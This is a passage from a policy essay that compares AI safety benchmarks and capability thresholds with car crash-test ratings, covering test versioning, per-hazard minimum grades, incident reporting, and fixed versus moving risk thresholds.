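Dating the ratings keeps buyers from treating five stars from 2022 as equal to five from 2026. Some AI tests already label their results in a similar way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a new safety index on December 1, labels its results as those at launch and directs readers to a page with current ones. AILuminate's rules are stricter than Euro NCAP's. Developers must state the version of the benchmark and declare results from withdrawn versions "obsolete". They may not advertise a grade for a system whose safety features have changed since the test.

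Grades for safe behavior lose value the way star ratings do. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use, but all the tested models did worse when prompts used tricks to get around their defenses. A buyer would need to know which test a grade came from.

Capability results behave differently, as an invented example shows. In March 2027, a developer tests Model A for the ability to break into company networks without human help, and publishes this label:

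| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, as of March 1, 2027 |
| Test | Network intrusion, version 1 |
| Conditions | All available tools, best of ten attempts |
| Score | 90% |
| Rule | A score below 60% rules out the ability |
| Finding | Cannot rule out the ability, so safeguards apply |
| Review due | September 1, 2027, or when version 2 appears |

Version 2 appears in July, with harder tasks and the same 60 percent rule. Several models take both versions, and their odds of solving a task are 20 times lower on version 2. Model A's odds fall from 9:1 to 0.45:1. Model B comes out in August and takes only version 2, so its version 1 score is an estimate.

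| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Finding under version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 31% | Ability ruled out |
| B | 99% (estimated) | 85% | Cannot rule out the ability |

Model A gets a warning on the old test but an all-clear on the harder one, even though the model hasn't changed. A harder crash test, by contrast, can only lower a car's star rating. Without the test version numbers, Model A's 90 percent on the old test would also look better than Model B's 85 percent on the harder one, although Model B has almost 13 times the odds of solving any given task.

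Version 2 also loosens the rule. A score of 60 percent on version 2 corresponds to 97 percent on version 1, so models that score between 60 and 97 percent on version 1 no longer need safeguards. That is justified if the version 2 tasks are still no harder than a real intrusion, but if they are harder, a dangerous model could be classified as harmless. A label should therefore also give the new limit on the version 1 scale, and someone other than the developer should check the reasons for the change.

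The conversion uses the simplest form of *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods that estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of whoever answers it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied such methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models to interpret, shorten and audit tests. The same approach might link old and new versions of a test. The approach would work less well if the new tasks needed different skills, because a single factor of 20 would not fit every model.

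Model A's all-clear needs an expiry date because people find better ways to use a model after its release. If new software made its odds of success five times higher, it would score 69 percent on version 2 and need safeguards again. A warning shouldn't expire just because time has passed, since a model doesn't lose abilities that way. A car becomes unrated when its rating expires, but for an AI model whose all-clear has expired, the cautious default would be to apply safeguards until someone tests it again.

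Expiry can't help once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because copies stay in use after the label expires. The evidence for an all-clear therefore has to be much stronger before such a release.

### Minimum scores in every area

Euro NCAP's minimum scores keep a carmaker from making up for a neglected area with excellent results elsewhere. Grades for safe AI behavior have the same problem. AILuminate bases its overall grade on the share of bad answers to 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, compared with the share for a reference system. Suppose the reference gives bad answers to 1 percent of the prompts for every hazard. Another chatbot gives 50 bad answers about weapons of mass destruction and none about anything else:

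- Its overall share is 50 / 12,000, or 0.42 percent. That is less than half the reference's share, so it gets "Very Good".
- Its share for weapons is 50 / 1,000, or 5 percent. That is five times the reference's share, so it gets "Poor".

MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, much as NHTSA publishes separate results for each crash test. A minimum grade for the worst hazards would go further by keeping this chatbot from getting "Very Good" overall.

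The Youth AI Safety Institute seems to apply a rule of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that ChatGPT for Teens refused sexual roleplay as promised but failed on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as "Red Lines". OpenAI says the tests didn't reflect how its protections for teenagers work.

For capability thresholds, the equivalent rule uses the highest result instead of the lowest. A model that could help build a biological weapon needs safeguards even if it is useless for cyberattacks. Developers' frameworks already work this way, with a separate threshold for each danger. Separate thresholds could fail when abilities combine. A model might be just below the threshold for biology and just below the one for working without supervision, yet be more dangerous than a model that barely crosses one of them.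 Euro NCAP's minimums don't address this problem, because a car's weaknesses don't usually reinforce each other.

### Retiring old tests

Dropping saturated tests saves money and gives the remaining tests more weight for both cars and AI, but there are better reasons to keep a few of them for AI. A low score on an easy test still rules out an ability, so the test remains useful for small, cheap models long after the leading models have saturated it. Keeping old tests also lets evaluators compare scores across versions, as in the example above.

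AI benchmarks can be cheap to keep running. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for several whole benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97 to 99 percent. NHTSA has no comparable shortcut for its fishhook rollover test.

The greater risk is that a developer drops the threshold along with the test, just when its models may have gained the dangerous capability the test was meant to detect. A developer should have to say whether it is dropping a test because the test was too easy or because its models now have that capability.

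### Checks against real-world harm

Records of real crashes showed that better-rated cars protect people better, and showed IIHS what its tests had missed. The AI equivalent would be to collect reports of harm and near misses and compare them with test results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the model of civil aviation, where airlines and authorities must report safety incidents and share what they learn. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in AI regulation.

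This could work well for common harms. Millions of people use chatbots, so researchers could check whether systems with better grades give fewer dangerous answers in real conversations. But few tests are ready for such a comparison. According to Weidinger and colleagues, less than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations as of December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

Capability thresholds mostly concern disasters that have never happened, so they can't be checked against real outcomes the way car ratings can. Kahane's study of head-on collisions needed 396 fatal crashes to detect a difference of about 20 percent. Suppose 100 AI models are each used for a year and none causes a catastrophe. The yearly risk per model could still be as high as 3 percent, because at that risk there is about a 5 percent chance that none of the 100 would cause one (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). We can't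 wait for enough disasters to measure the risk more precisely.

Researchers can check some of the steps that would lead to a disaster. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) reports that researchers in Europe start with historical data on threats such as biological weapons, then measure how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. Near misses also help, as when the break-in at Hugging Face showed, without any deaths, that OpenAI had underestimated a model. But a year without harm proves little, since the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous.

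### Fixed or moving thresholds

People who work on AI thresholds disagree about whether to tie them to an absolute level of harm or to let them move as AI advances.

The argument for fixed thresholds is that an attack kills the same number of people regardless of what other models can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, and recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators would reach the same conclusion. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) favors capability thresholds over risk thresholds, but it also recommends setting them when the test is designed, before anyone has results.

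Moving thresholds can hide a steady rise in risk. Many developers judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a baseline such as existing models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps shifting, total risk can grow unnoticed. If each new model adds 10 percent to the risk and then becomes part of the baseline, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high (1.1^10).

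The case for moving thresholds is that the harm an ability can do depends on the world it is used in. When software companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their products, a model that could have broken into many systems last year may get into few of them today. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that thresholds will change as they are regularly reassessed, because society adapts to AI and nobody can foresee the right safeguards for much more capable systems. A fixed threshold also keeps early guesses in place. If a guess was far too cautious, developers spend money on safeguards for harmless models that could have gone to safeguards for dangerous ones.

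AILuminate combines a fixed standard with a relative one. To earn its top grade, "Excellent", a system must give bad answers to no more than 0.1 percent of prompts, regardless of how other systems perform. The other grades depend on a reference system, which MLCommons builds from the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A chatbot that gives 1 percent bad answers is "Very Good" when the reference gives 2 percent, but only "Fair" once the reference improves to 0.5 percent. These relative grades become stricter as the field improves, so they can keep distinguishing between products. The same method would weaken a capability threshold, because a threshold that moves with the leading models becomes looser as they improve.

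Much of the disagreement over raising a threshold disappears when the reason for raising it is clear. Suppose 100 people a year use AI to attempt a certain attack and 2 percent succeed, which means two successful attacks a year. If better defenses cut the success rate to 0.5 percent, there is one successful attack every two years, and the threshold can rise without exceeding the level of harm that people had accepted. If instead a rival releases a similar model without safeguards and the number of attempts doubles, there are four successful attacks a year. The first developer can truthfully say that removing its own safeguards would add little risk, but the world has become more dangerous. Better defenses and better evidence are good reasons to raise a threshold, but a rival's release is not, at least for harms as severe as a biological attack.

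It also matters who judges the reasons, and at present developers do most of the judging. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would instead have government agencies set common hazard levels and test them against real incidents. Euro NCAP, where carmakers have no vote, is closer to the US proposal.

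Independent testers also need access to the products they rate. Any Euro NCAP member can have a car tested without the maker's consent. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met its criteria but have no grade, because the companies prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. Under a voluntary scheme like that, a developer can decline the test if it expects its model to cross a threshold.
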